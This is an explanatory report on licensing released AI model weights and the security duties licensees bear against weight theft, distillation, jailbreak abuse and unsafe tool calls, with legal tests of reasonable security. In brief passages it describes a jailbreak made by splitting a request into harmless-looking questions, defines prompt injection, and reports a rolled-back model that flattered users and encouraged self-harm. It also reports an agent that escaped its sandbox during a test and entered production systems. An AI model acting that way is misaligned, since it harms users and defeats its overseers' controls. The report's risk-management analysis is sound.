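# Security duties for released model weights: protecting against model extraction, jailbreak abuse and unsafe tool calls

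## Who holds released weights and what can go wrong

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Some developers keep their weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release the weights, either by publishing the files or by giving them to chosen companies under a licence. The licensor, usually the developer, grants rights in the weights, and the licensee receives and runs them. The licensee also takes over work that the developer would otherwise do: guarding the weights, filtering abusive requests, and limiting what the model can do to other computer systems. A security duty would oblige the licensee to do that work to a reasonable standard. How much the duty should require depends a good deal on how the developer released the weights.

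The NTIA, the US government's advisory agency on telecommunications and information policy, describes weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. In a language model, software converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training is the long and costly search for weights that make these predictions good, and the resulting weights are stored in a set of files.

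Anyone with the files, suitable hardware and commonly available software can run the model without connecting to the developer's computers. Copying takes no special skill. A model with 120 billion weights, at half a byte each, takes up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The holder can also alter the model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise changing the licensed weights. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. In his comparison, some companies control the customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home.

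A developer that keeps its weights private can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. The paper contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI cannot withdraw because it published the weights for download. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, such a fix works only where holders choose to install it.

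Many holders are ordinary businesses. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they run Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in production, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. The online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from American coding tools to such models and reported a 90% fall in coding costs, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The same article cites a Capgemini survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year. Firms also value being able to inspect and adapt a model, and to keep running it if the developer withdraws it. But a company that changed models to save money may be reluctant to spend the savings on safeguards.

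### Five forms of release

Public download is the most open form of release. The Chinese model GLM 5.2, for instance, came out under the MIT License, which allows unrestricted commercial use and requires no registration. The developer does not know who has the files. Its only remaining protection is what it trained into the model, and holders can remove much of that by fine-tuning. A developer may publish filters alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for a holder to disable.

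With a gated download, people apply for the files, accept terms and wait for approval. Meta released its first LLaMA model to researchers this way in February 2023. The developer can reject applicants, keep a register of those it accepts and notify them when it finds a fault. Once an approved applicant has the files, though, the developer has little more technical control than it would after a public download.

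Under an on-premises commercial licence, a named customer runs the model on machines it controls. The security firm TrendAI offers this kind of arrangement with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. ITPro's *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal* reports that customers decide where the model runs, which version they use and who has access, and that some work with restricted external connections. Nemotron's weights are already open, but a developer could license secret weights in the same way. The developer would then depend on its contract for nearly everything, including the right to audit, deadlines for installing updates, prompt breach reports and deletion of the files when the licence ends. It could also supply a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags them, but this would work only if the customer left it switched on.

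When a cloud partner hosts a model, the cloud company holds the weights, and its customers send requests to the model without receiving them. The host can still do most of what the developer would do, including filtering, keeping logs, suspending accounts and replacing a faulty version, but the developer has to rely on it to do so. A host may leave some of the security work to its customers. Microsoft scans prominent models in its Azure AI Foundry catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, but according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, it expects customers to use the catalogue's information to judge how far to trust a model.

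The developer can also deliver the model inside sealed hardware that keeps the weights encrypted and unlocks them only for approved software. The developer then still chooses the version and the built-in filters, even though the machine is in the licensee's building.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) surveyed policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposed tiers of openness that would depend on a risk assessment.

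### How controls pass to the organisation that runs the weights

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models. Introducing it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, Scovetta (2026) described it as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* gives the fullest account of its contents.

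Microsoft and NVIDIA say that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, not on open weights alone, and that open and closed models can share many of the same risks. Closed models often come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models are often distributed as files without these controls. Since anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", and the organisation running the weights may have to supply replacements.

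Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before running it, to confirm that nobody has tampered with the file the developer published. If the model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. Retraining a model and distributing new weights can take too long to counter a new attack, so they also recommend layers of defense that a company can update quickly: input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Companies should also watch for new variants of the model, changes in the repositories that distribute it, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities, and act promptly, since attackers may be reading the same reports.

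NVIDIA and Microsoft group 30 types of risk into five categories: bias, content, cybersecurity, data protection, and the way people and AI interact. They have since started to turn this scheme into tests, and on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses and measuring whether a fix worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has also built the scheme into a public safety index. The index includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, to check that models remain useful with stronger safeguards.

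All of this is advice, so a licensor that wants it followed would have to write it into the licence. It also addresses companies' own risks, which only partly overlap with everyone else's. A company has more reason to stop its chatbot leaking customer records than to stop a stranger using it to prepare a crime against someone else. None of the five categories covers theft of the weights. That makes sense for guidance about files anyone can download, but theft is a main concern for a developer that licenses secret weights to a few customers.

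A company that takes over the controls by hosting its own model may also take on the liability. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that such a company may have no provider to indemnify it for harmful or inaccurate outputs.

### Three dangers and the people behind them

An attacker can obtain a model through weight theft or query extraction. Weight theft is the copying of the model's files by an intruder or an insider. LLaMA leaked in a similar way when someone posted a link to its files on a public message board, about a week after Meta began supplying it to approved researchers. In query extraction, the attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to recover its parameters or, more commonly, its abilities. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. For example, a rival might put a million questions to a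 licensee's customer-service assistant and train its own assistant on the replies.

Jailbreak abuse starts with an input that makes a model give help it was trained or filtered to refuse. For example, if a travel company's chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a user may still get the explanation by splitting the request into a series of harmless-looking questions. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an analysis of open-weight models, treats attacks spread over several messages as a weakness that companies must address before they can deploy such models safely. It recommends layered controls around the model.

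A tool call is a model's request that software act for it, for example by running code, sending an email or changing a file. It is unsafe when the action does damage or goes beyond what the model's operator meant to allow. During a safety test in July 2026, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Straight Arrow News reported that OpenAI had lowered the models' safety requirements for the test. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that the agent ran on a closed model, although the incident soon became part of the American debate about restricting open ones. An attacker can also cause an unsafe call through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or other material so that the model reads them and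 follows them against its user's wishes.

A licence term works differently depending on who causes the harm. An outside attacker has no agreement with anyone, so the licensor can only require the licensee to keep that person out. The licensee's own users, meaning its staff and customers, have valid accounts, so the licensee needs filters, limits on each account, logs and the willingness to close accounts. A licensee acting in bad faith may have signed the licence in order to strip out the safeguards or pass the files on. A duty to maintain safeguards will not prevent that, but it gives the licensor grounds to sue or to end the licence. After a public download without registration, the licensor may not learn whom to sue.

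### Where a duty makes sense

The table assumes a licensee that is willing to comply.

| Form of release | Theft or extraction | Jailbreak abuse | Unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | No duty for the published files; possible duty for a private derivative | Duty on a service the licensee offers to others | Duty wherever the licensee connects tools |
| Gated download | Duty not to pass the files on, with basic access controls | As for public download | As for public download |
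| On-premises licence | Full duty over files, backups and derivatives | Licensee runs the filters and monitors its users | Licensee sets and limits permissions |
| Cloud partner | Host guards the files; customer guards its account keys | Host filters; customer answers for its own users | Whoever connects the tools, usually the customer |
| Sealed hardware | Licensee guards the device and reports tampering | Developer's filters can run inside; licensee controls accounts | Licensee sets permissions outside the device |

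A duty to keep model weights secret is useful only if the weights aren't already public. Nobody needs to steal or distil a bank's copy of a model that is free to download. The bank's private derivative can still need protection. If the bank has fine-tuned the model on records of past fraud, the new weights may reveal some of those records or give a thief an ability the public version lacks. The bank would want to protect such a model in any case. A licensor has its own reason to require protection when the derivative is more dangerous than the original or was trained on other people's data. A lack of safeguards alone is a weak reason to require it, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, as Casper and colleagues report.

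Customers of a licensee's live service can try to persuade the model to get around a jailbreak filter, but they cannot switch the filter off. Anyone it stops can still download a public model's weights and run them without it, which is the main objection to requiring such filters. Cappos called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which is fair for people who hold the weights. The objection is strong for a small model that runs on a laptop, but it weakens as models grow. Running a model privately takes some skill and, for the largest models, a lot of equipment. Holding a trillion weights at half a byte each takes 500 gigabytes of memory. Even for a small model, a duty on the live service would keep the licensee from supplying the harmful help itself.

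The form of release matters much less for tool calls. The damage a model can do through tools depends on which accounts, files and networks it is connected to, and in most deployments the licensee or its customer makes those connections. A developer that has published its weights cannot know that a licensee has given the model access to a payroll system, but the licensee can know this and revoke the access. This part of the duty also depends least on the weights themselves, because a limit on what an account may do still holds after someone has jailbroken the model or removed its safety training.

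## What model licences ask of licensees today

Published model licences vary widely in how much security work they require. Some require the licensee to filter the model's output. Others only forbid the licensee to remove the developer's safeguards or pass the files on, and many require little more than a copyright notice. Open-weight licences are becoming more customised, as Cooley points out, so a company can't assume that the terms it accepted for one model apply to the next. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* describes a survey of 68 models that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk carried out in May 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, O'Grady classed half as "open weights" and half as "weights available". By analogy with software, "weights available" seems to mean that people can get the files but face limits on using them.

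### Adding filters or human review

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX [dev] Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025) apply to companies that run the lab's FLUX image models on their own machines as part of an app or website. These companies must either maintain filters that prevent unlawful or infringing images, or review the images before showing or sending them to anyone. The duty starts with the first use, whatever the company's size. An advertising agency that makes a few images a week could have an employee check each one, while a public image generator would in practice need automatic filters.

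The terms set no minimum share of unlawful images that those filters must stop, and they don't mention users who deliberately try to get round them, so a company with a weak filter could argue that it has complied. Black Forest Labs can raise the standard later, because it reserves the right to require filters that it provides or endorses, and the licensee pays for any re-engineering this involves. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) allow it to impose only "reasonable (zumutbare)" filters, the German word meaning what one can fairly expect of someone. Under the 2025 text, it could in principle have insisted on a filter that blocked a lot of legitimate work.

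Licensees must also report how much they use the model, for example by counting the images it generates, or install tracking software if Black Forest Labs asks. They must delete the model and all derivatives when the licence ends. Black Forest Labs can also order deletion earlier by giving notice. This comes closest to restoring the developer's power to withdraw a faulty model, although it works only on licensees who comply.

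Black Forest Labs' *Developer Terms of Service* (2025), which form part of the same agreement, also cover the licensee's customers. A flow-down clause requires the licensee to bind its users to terms at least as protective of Black Forest Labs as the licensee's own. The licensee must also cut off a user as soon as it learns of a breach or Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects one. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms*, for example, let customers of its hosting service fine-tune the model only with the service's own tools, and forbid them to download or export the result.

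Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* also makes filtering or review a condition of free use. An earlier licence, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, prohibited users from circumventing protections but did not require them to run any. Compliance need not take much work, since the *FLUX.2-dev* download includes filters for both prompts and images, according to the model's public description. The company also warns there that it may approach known deployers at random to check that they filter or review. People download the model about 320,000 times a month, so these checks can reach only a small share of them. The licence does not oblige deployers to answer, but Black Forest Labs can end it at any time by giving notice.

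NVIDIA went further in its licence for Sana, another image generator, by naming the filter. In a January 2025 copy of the licence, licensees must pass every input to Sana or any derivative through a "Safe Model", defined as ShieldGemma-2B, a Google guard model that covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. If they release a derivative under their own terms, those terms must include Sana's use limits, which refer to the filter.

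A named filter makes compliance easy to check, since it depends on whether the licensee ran its inputs through ShieldGemma-2B. But a licensee would have to keep running that model even after a better one appeared, and a filter on inputs can miss a harmless-looking prompt that produces a harmful image. NVIDIA also requires licensees to ensure that no such content gets through, which no filter can guarantee. These problems matter fairly little in practice, because this licence permits only research and evaluation.

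xAI (2025) chose a general standard for Grok 2, a language model. Its licensees must implement "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight", suited to their use. This wording could cover much more than images. A company that let the model send payments would presumably need closer human oversight than one that used it to draft letters. It would get no guidance from the licence on how much closer, though, and might find out only in a dispute.

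### Keeping the safeguards that came with the model

A developer can also require licensees to leave its protections in place. NVIDIA added such a clause to its general model licence, relaxed it within months, and left it out of the successor licence.

In the June version of its Open Model License, NVIDIA (2024) encouraged licensees to take reasonable measures to mitigate harm and prohibited illegal uses, but did not mention guardrails. By the following April, NVIDIA (2025) had added a rule that any licensee that bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost its rights. The rule made no exception for a licensee that replaced a guardrail with a better one. It also applied regardless of intent, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on medical questions and unintentionally made it less likely to refuse dangerous ones might have lost its licence without knowing.

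In October NVIDIA (2025) began allowing licensees to remove a guardrail if they replace it with a "substantially similar Guardrail" appropriate for their use. This was a sensible change because it lets a bank, for example, replace NVIDIA's filter with one designed to detect financial fraud. But the bank must judge for itself whether the two are similar enough, and if it judges wrongly, its licence still ends automatically.

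Even in its strict form, the clause protected only what NVIDIA had shipped, so a licensee did not have to add a filter to a model that came without one. The clause also covered only the licensee's own actions, so a customer who jailbroke the licensee's chatbot would not have put the licensee in breach.

NVIDIA (2025) had already left the penalty for disabling safeguards out of the separate licence it issued in December for its Nemotron models. The Open Model Agreement, which NVIDIA (2026) published in April, also drops this penalty. Much of the new text follows Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The grant is irrevocable, except that a licensee loses its rights if it sues anyone over a claim that the model or its output infringes a copyright or patent.

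NVIDIA has since moved to a licence that it did not write alone. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced in May that NVIDIA would use the foundation's permissive OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases in four model families. The foundation presented this as an alternative to restrictive terms and a patchwork of legal frameworks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) came out under that licence in August. Two months later, NVIDIA and Microsoft published guidance that covers far more than the old clause did, but a company can ignore it without losing its licence.

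NVIDIA's older Community Model License, still posted in a version from April 2025, keeps the strict ban on removing guardrails and extends it to those in derivative models (NVIDIA, 2025). A company that runs two NVIDIA models may therefore be free to remove the safeguards from one but lose its licence if it removes them from the other.

### Keeping the files inside the organisation

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs and released the code and weights on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Google DeepMind (2024) licenses the code under Apache 2.0, but the weights have separate, much stricter terms.

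Researchers apply for the model parameters of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* by submitting a form with their name, an organisational email address and the details of a non-commercial organisation. Google decides at its sole discretion whom to accept. Recipients may use the parameters only if they got them directly from Google, and may share them only within their own organisation. Each file contains an identifier unique to the request, so Google could trace an unaltered file found on a public site to the request it came from. Google may keep the request and time-stamped records of access and download to monitor compliance and investigate violations, and it retains them even if the researcher deletes their Google account.

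These conditions affect how institutions run their computers. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page says that the university supplies the software on its computing cluster, but users must obtain the weights themselves. Monash says this is to ensure they understand the legal limits. As a result, the cluster probably holds several separately marked copies, each of which somebody has to protect.

The form has no instructions for doing that, and no mention of encryption, access controls or a duty to report a theft. A researcher who emailed the file to a colleague at another university would clearly break the rule on sharing, but if an intruder copied it from a badly protected server, it is much less clear that the researcher "shared" it.

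Google DeepMind took a more relaxed approach to AlphaGenome, a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow holders to pass on the parameters if they attach the terms and mark any changes. Holders who give the parameters to a particular recipient must make sure that the recipient is a non-commercial organisation and will use them only for non-commercial purposes. The terms also do not rule out public release, so a duty to guard the files against theft would make little sense.

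Google DeepMind's licence controls how people use AlphaGenome and its derivatives. Derivatives include any model that someone makes behave like AlphaGenome by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs, and the licence explicitly mentions distillation. If a university trained an imitation on AlphaGenome's predictions, the non-commercial limit would still apply, even though the copy would contain none of the original weights. NVIDIA's Community Model License defines derivatives in almost the same way.

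The confidentiality clause in Black Forest Labs' developer terms comes closest to a general standard of care. It requires licensees to protect confidential information as they would protect their own, so a company with poor security could comply without improving it. The clause also excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the licensee, so it probably does little to protect the FLUX [dev] weights, which people can download from Hugging Face after accepting the licence.

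### Licences without a security duty

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a Chinese language model released in July 2026, has a custom licence with no term on safeguards. One of its two main conditions requires a company that sells access to language models to have a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using the model commercially, if the company's group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The other requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Neither condition applies to purely internal use.

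The Kimi K3 licence requires users to obey the law. A hosting company with $19 million in annual revenue that did so and kept the copyright notice could comply while offering the model to the public with no filters, logs or identity checks. Moonshot AI could add security duties to its separate agreements with larger hosts, which are likely to serve many more people.

The MIT License requires licensees to preserve the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 adds some duties, such as marking changed files, and ends the patent rights of a licensee that sues over patents in the work. Neither licence imposes a security duty. Sometimes two sets of permissive terms apply to one model. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* page offers a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai for download under the Open Model Agreement and lists the MIT License as additional information. Neither set of terms requires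 the licensee to filter anything.

### What a breach costs

Most developers rely on the right to end the licence and on an indemnity, the licensee's promise to cover claims that others bring against the developer.

| Licence | What ends it | What the licensee must do with its copies | Claims by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs, self-hosted terms (2025) | Black Forest Labs' decision, if it reasonably believes there is a violation | Delete the model and derivatives | Licensee indemnifies, including for missing filters |
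| Black Forest Labs, non-commercial licence v2.1 | Any breach, automatically | Stop using and distributing them | Licensee indemnifies, including for missing filters |
| NVIDIA, Sana | Any violation, immediately | No deletion term | Licensee answers for damage from inadequate filtering |
| xAI, Grok 2 | Any breach, immediately | Delete the model and derivatives | No indemnity |
| NVIDIA, Open Model License (October 2025) | Removing a guardrail without a similar replacement, or suing over copyright or patents | No deletion term | Licensee indemnifies |
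| NVIDIA, Community Model License | Any failure to comply, automatically | Destroy all copies and certify this on request | Licensee indemnifies |
| NVIDIA, Open Model Agreement (2026) | Suing over copyright or patents | No deletion term | Licensee indemnifies |
| Google DeepMind, AlphaGenome | Google's decision | Delete all copies immediately | Licensee indemnifies for unlawful use or breach |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | No termination clause | No deletion term | No indemnity |

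Losing the licence is a severe penalty for a company that has built a product on the model, but not for a licensee acting in bad faith. None of these licences sets a lesser penalty, such as a fixed payment for each week without a filter. Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) are the most lenient, because the company will normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending the licence. A court might not uphold such clauses.

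A developer also has to find out about a breach before it can act. Black Forest Labs may send an independent accountant to inspect a commercial licensee's books, but only to check that it has paid the right fees. The accountant could confirm that the licensee had counted its images accurately without learning that it had switched off its filter. Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome terms allow for slow discovery by permitting legal claims for at least two years after Google learned, or should have learned, of the facts.

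### Extraction, jailbreaks and tool calls

Several developers restrict distillation. Black Forest Labs has the broadest wording. A licensee must not use outputs to train or distil other AI models, "allow or facilitate" anyone else, including its own users, to do so, or allow excessive request volumes. It is unclear whether "allow" requires the licensee to watch for customers harvesting millions of images, or covers only harvesting that the licensee knows about and tolerates. The terms do not settle this by requiring rate limits or monitoring. They do reduce the exposure by forbidding self-hosting licensees to offer the model to third parties through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software query it directly.

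Model licences cover theft by an intruder even less. Black Forest Labs requires licensees to keep their accounts secure and promptly report any suspected unauthorised access to those accounts, but it doesn't require them to report that someone has copied the weights from their server.

The AlphaGenome terms forbid users from trying to "override or circumvent safety filters", which in effect bans jailbreaking. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a policy for NVIDIA NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, prohibits both jailbreaking and prompt injection, and users who violate it can lose their accounts. Both rules prohibit attacks on a model, so a licensee could comply with them even if its own chatbot had no protection against jailbreaks by customers.

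Black Forest Labs' EU developer terms cover tool calls under "Tasks", defined as actions the models or services take on the licensee's behalf, including "use of tools or skills". The licensee is responsible for the consequences of tasks that its input causes, even though the terms warn that it may be unable to see or control a task while it is running. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) makes users responsible for judging whether a task's result is suitable, in particular through human review. That review may come too late if the model has already deleted a file or sent an email. Black Forest Labs does not require the licensee to restrict permissions or approve risky actions beforehand, although these controls could prevent an unsafe call.

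Neither the licences in the table nor the conditions on the AlphaFold 3 request form require a licensee to protect the weight files from intruders, test its service against jailbreaks or limit what the model can do through tools. Developers rarely publish the contracts they negotiate with individual customers, and some may well require more, particularly where the weights are still secret.

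## What reasonable security means in law, and where weight-security laws stop

Many security duties use words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", as xAI's licence for Grok 2 does, so licensees need some idea of how a court would read them. American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, and they also consider industry practice. Laws that deal directly with model weights are newer, and most place duties on the developer.

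### Weighing cost against expected harm

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known version of the cost test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), which concerned an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a pier, drifted against a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The attendant had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury that would follow (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. The court held that the barge's owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours and therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

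The result depends on the circumstances. Hand noted that the danger was greater in a storm or in a crowded harbour where tugs constantly moved barges. Similarly, a server that holds secret weights and accepts connections from the internet needs more protection than an isolated machine running a model anyone can download.

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) adapts this reasoning to data security. The Sedona Conference is a legal research institute, so its test doesn't bind courts, and it wrote the test for personal information rather than weights. Under the test, a company's security is unreasonable if another control would burden the company and others by less than it would benefit the claimant and others:

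B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden, P is the probability of harm, and H is the size of the harm. Subscript 1 refers to the controls the company had, and subscript 2 refers to the alternative controls the claimant says it should have had.

Suppose a licensee could spend $40,000 a year on a control that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million leak from 3% to 1%. The control would reduce the expected harm from $150,000 a year to $50,000. That $100,000 reduction is more than the control costs, so the licensee should have it.

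This assumes the whole $5 million counts. Suppose $1 million would fall on the licensee, $800,000 on the licensor, and the remaining $3.2 million on strangers whom criminals defraud with the stolen model.

| Whose losses count | Loss from one leak | Expected harm removed each year | Is the $40,000 control due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | $1 million | $20,000 | No |
| Licensee and licensor | $1.8 million | $36,000 | No |
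| Licensee, licensor and strangers | $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |

The control is required only if the losses that count exceed $2 million. A licensee that considers only its own losses would rationally refuse to buy it, and so would one that also considers the licensor's.

The Sedona Conference's test counts harm to "others" only if it is legally actionable, meaning that someone could sue over it. The victims in this example could sue the criminals, if they could find them. It is much less certain that they could sue the licensee, and the test does not specify which kind of claim is needed. A licence could avoid the problem by stating whose losses count.

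The probabilities are also hard to know. The Sedona Conference answers that security professionals already have methods for estimating them, though it acknowledges that Hand himself had doubts about using the formula as arithmetic. A court may not need a precise figure. With $5 million at stake, the control is worth $40,000 if it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by more than 0.8 percentage points, so the two sides could disagree widely about the risk and still agree on whether the control is worth the money.

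The burden of a control includes its price, the staff time and interruptions it involves, and any loss of usefulness to customers. A filter that blocks many legitimate requests could therefore fail the test even if the software were free. The burden also includes any new risks the control creates. For example, encrypting traffic between two computers may protect the data but hide an attack in progress.

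Lack of money is not in itself a defence under the Sedona test. A company that does little good and creates a large risk might have to adopt a control even if doing so would put it out of business. A small medical charity would have a better argument, because the loss of its services would count as part of the burden.

The Sedona Conference would judge a company by the risks it knew or reasonably could have known about at the time. A licensee would not be at fault for failing to stop a kind of attack that nobody had discovered. But a good plan does not help a company that failed to carry it out.

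The Sedona Conference would presume that a company's security was unreasonable if the company ignored a control customary in its industry. The company could respond that the custom was unwise, that its risks were smaller or different, that it had an equally effective alternative, or that the control would have cost at least as much as it was worth. Following the custom is a weaker defence, because a whole industry can be too lax.

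Licensees probably don't have many such customs yet. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance is only advice, and a custom has to be something companies generally do. But the Sedona Conference accepts that private contracts can create a custom, and gives the example of the security standard for businesses that take card payments. If most licensors required the same protection for weight files, a court might eventually expect it of licensees whose contracts didn't mention it.

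### LabMD and the problem of vague orders

A cost-benefit test can help a court judge a company's past conduct, but it is less useful to a company deciding what to do next. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, faced this problem when it ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable security.

LabMD's billing manager had LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on a work computer, against company policy. The manager was using it to share a folder that included a file with the personal details of 9,300 people, and a data-security company downloaded that file in 2008. In 2016 the FTC found that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. It ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to the company's size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data.

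The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. Tjoflat (2018), in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, explained why by imagining an attempt to enforce it. The FTC complains that LabMD lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme does not need x, and the FTC's expert disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge decide between them. If the judge requires x anyway, the FTC can then ask for y and z, until the court is in effect managing the company. The court also thought it unfair to impose penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation, or each day of violation, for disobeying such a vague command.

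The ruling did not change the general duty of reasonable security. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was unlawful, and objected only to the order. It suggested the FTC could have enforced a narrower order requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. Three years earlier, in a case against the Wyndham hotel group, another appeals court had accepted that the FTC Act gave companies enough notice that regulators would weigh the costs and benefits of their security.

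Judges often interpret the word "reasonable" in contracts, so LabMD does not void a licence term that requires reasonable security. The case may still make it harder for a licensor to get a court order requiring the licensee to improve its security, as opposed to money after a breach. A federal injunction must describe what it requires in reasonable detail, and "maintain reasonable security" is probably not detailed enough.

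The FTC changed its approach after losing the case. Its orders from 2019 still required a general security programme, but they added specific safeguards for each company's failings, such as access controls, encryption and yearly staff training. They also required outside assessors to show the evidence behind their conclusions, and senior officers to certify compliance every year. The FTC has kept to this pattern since. In June 2026, according to National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* (2026), it gave final approval to an order against Illuminate Education, which held data on school students. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* lists requirements including multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) and regular reviews of who has access.

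The FTC can use these powers against a licensee as well as a developer. To call a practice unfair, though, it has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so it would have an easier case against a licensee that leaked its customers' chatbot conversations than against one that lost a licensor's secret weights.

### Credit for following a named framework

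Some US states deal with the uncertainty by rewarding companies that follow a recognised security framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* gives a company a defence against tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) over a data breach. To qualify, the company must follow a written programme that reasonably conforms to a framework on Ohio's list, which includes several publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the ISO 27000 series of standards. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

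Ohio scales the programme to the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of better tools. It therefore makes more allowance for limited funds than the Sedona test does. Texas law protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary (punitive) damages, with requirements that depend on headcount. According to CIS's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State*, a business with 20 to 99 employees must adopt a basic set of controls, while one with 100 or more needs a broader framework.

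To qualify in Iowa, a company must also spend at least its "maximum probable loss" on its security programme, which Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains as the possible damage multiplied by its probability. A 3% chance of a $5 million leak would require spending $150,000 a year. The rule is easy to check, but it rewards spending whether or not the money makes anyone safer. A company that reduced the risk cheaply could fail to qualify until it recalculated its loss.

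These laws would do little for a licensor or licensee in a dispute over stolen weights. Ohio's defence covers breaches of personal information that create a risk of identity theft or other fraud. It could help a bank whose fine-tuned model revealed customer records, but probably not one that lost a model containing no personal data. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists such laws in nine states and warns that they do not remove contractual liability or prevent regulators from acting. A licensor could still sue a licensee for breaking the licence.

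The idea could still work well in a licence. A licensor could agree to treat a licensee as compliant if it followed a named framework and a short list of extra controls for weights. The extra controls would matter because the frameworks on Ohio's list are for computer security in general, so a company could follow one closely and still have no defence against jailbreaks.

### What trade-secret law expects of the owner

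Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. EU law has a similar requirement. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are no longer secret, even if they are labelled confidential in the licence.

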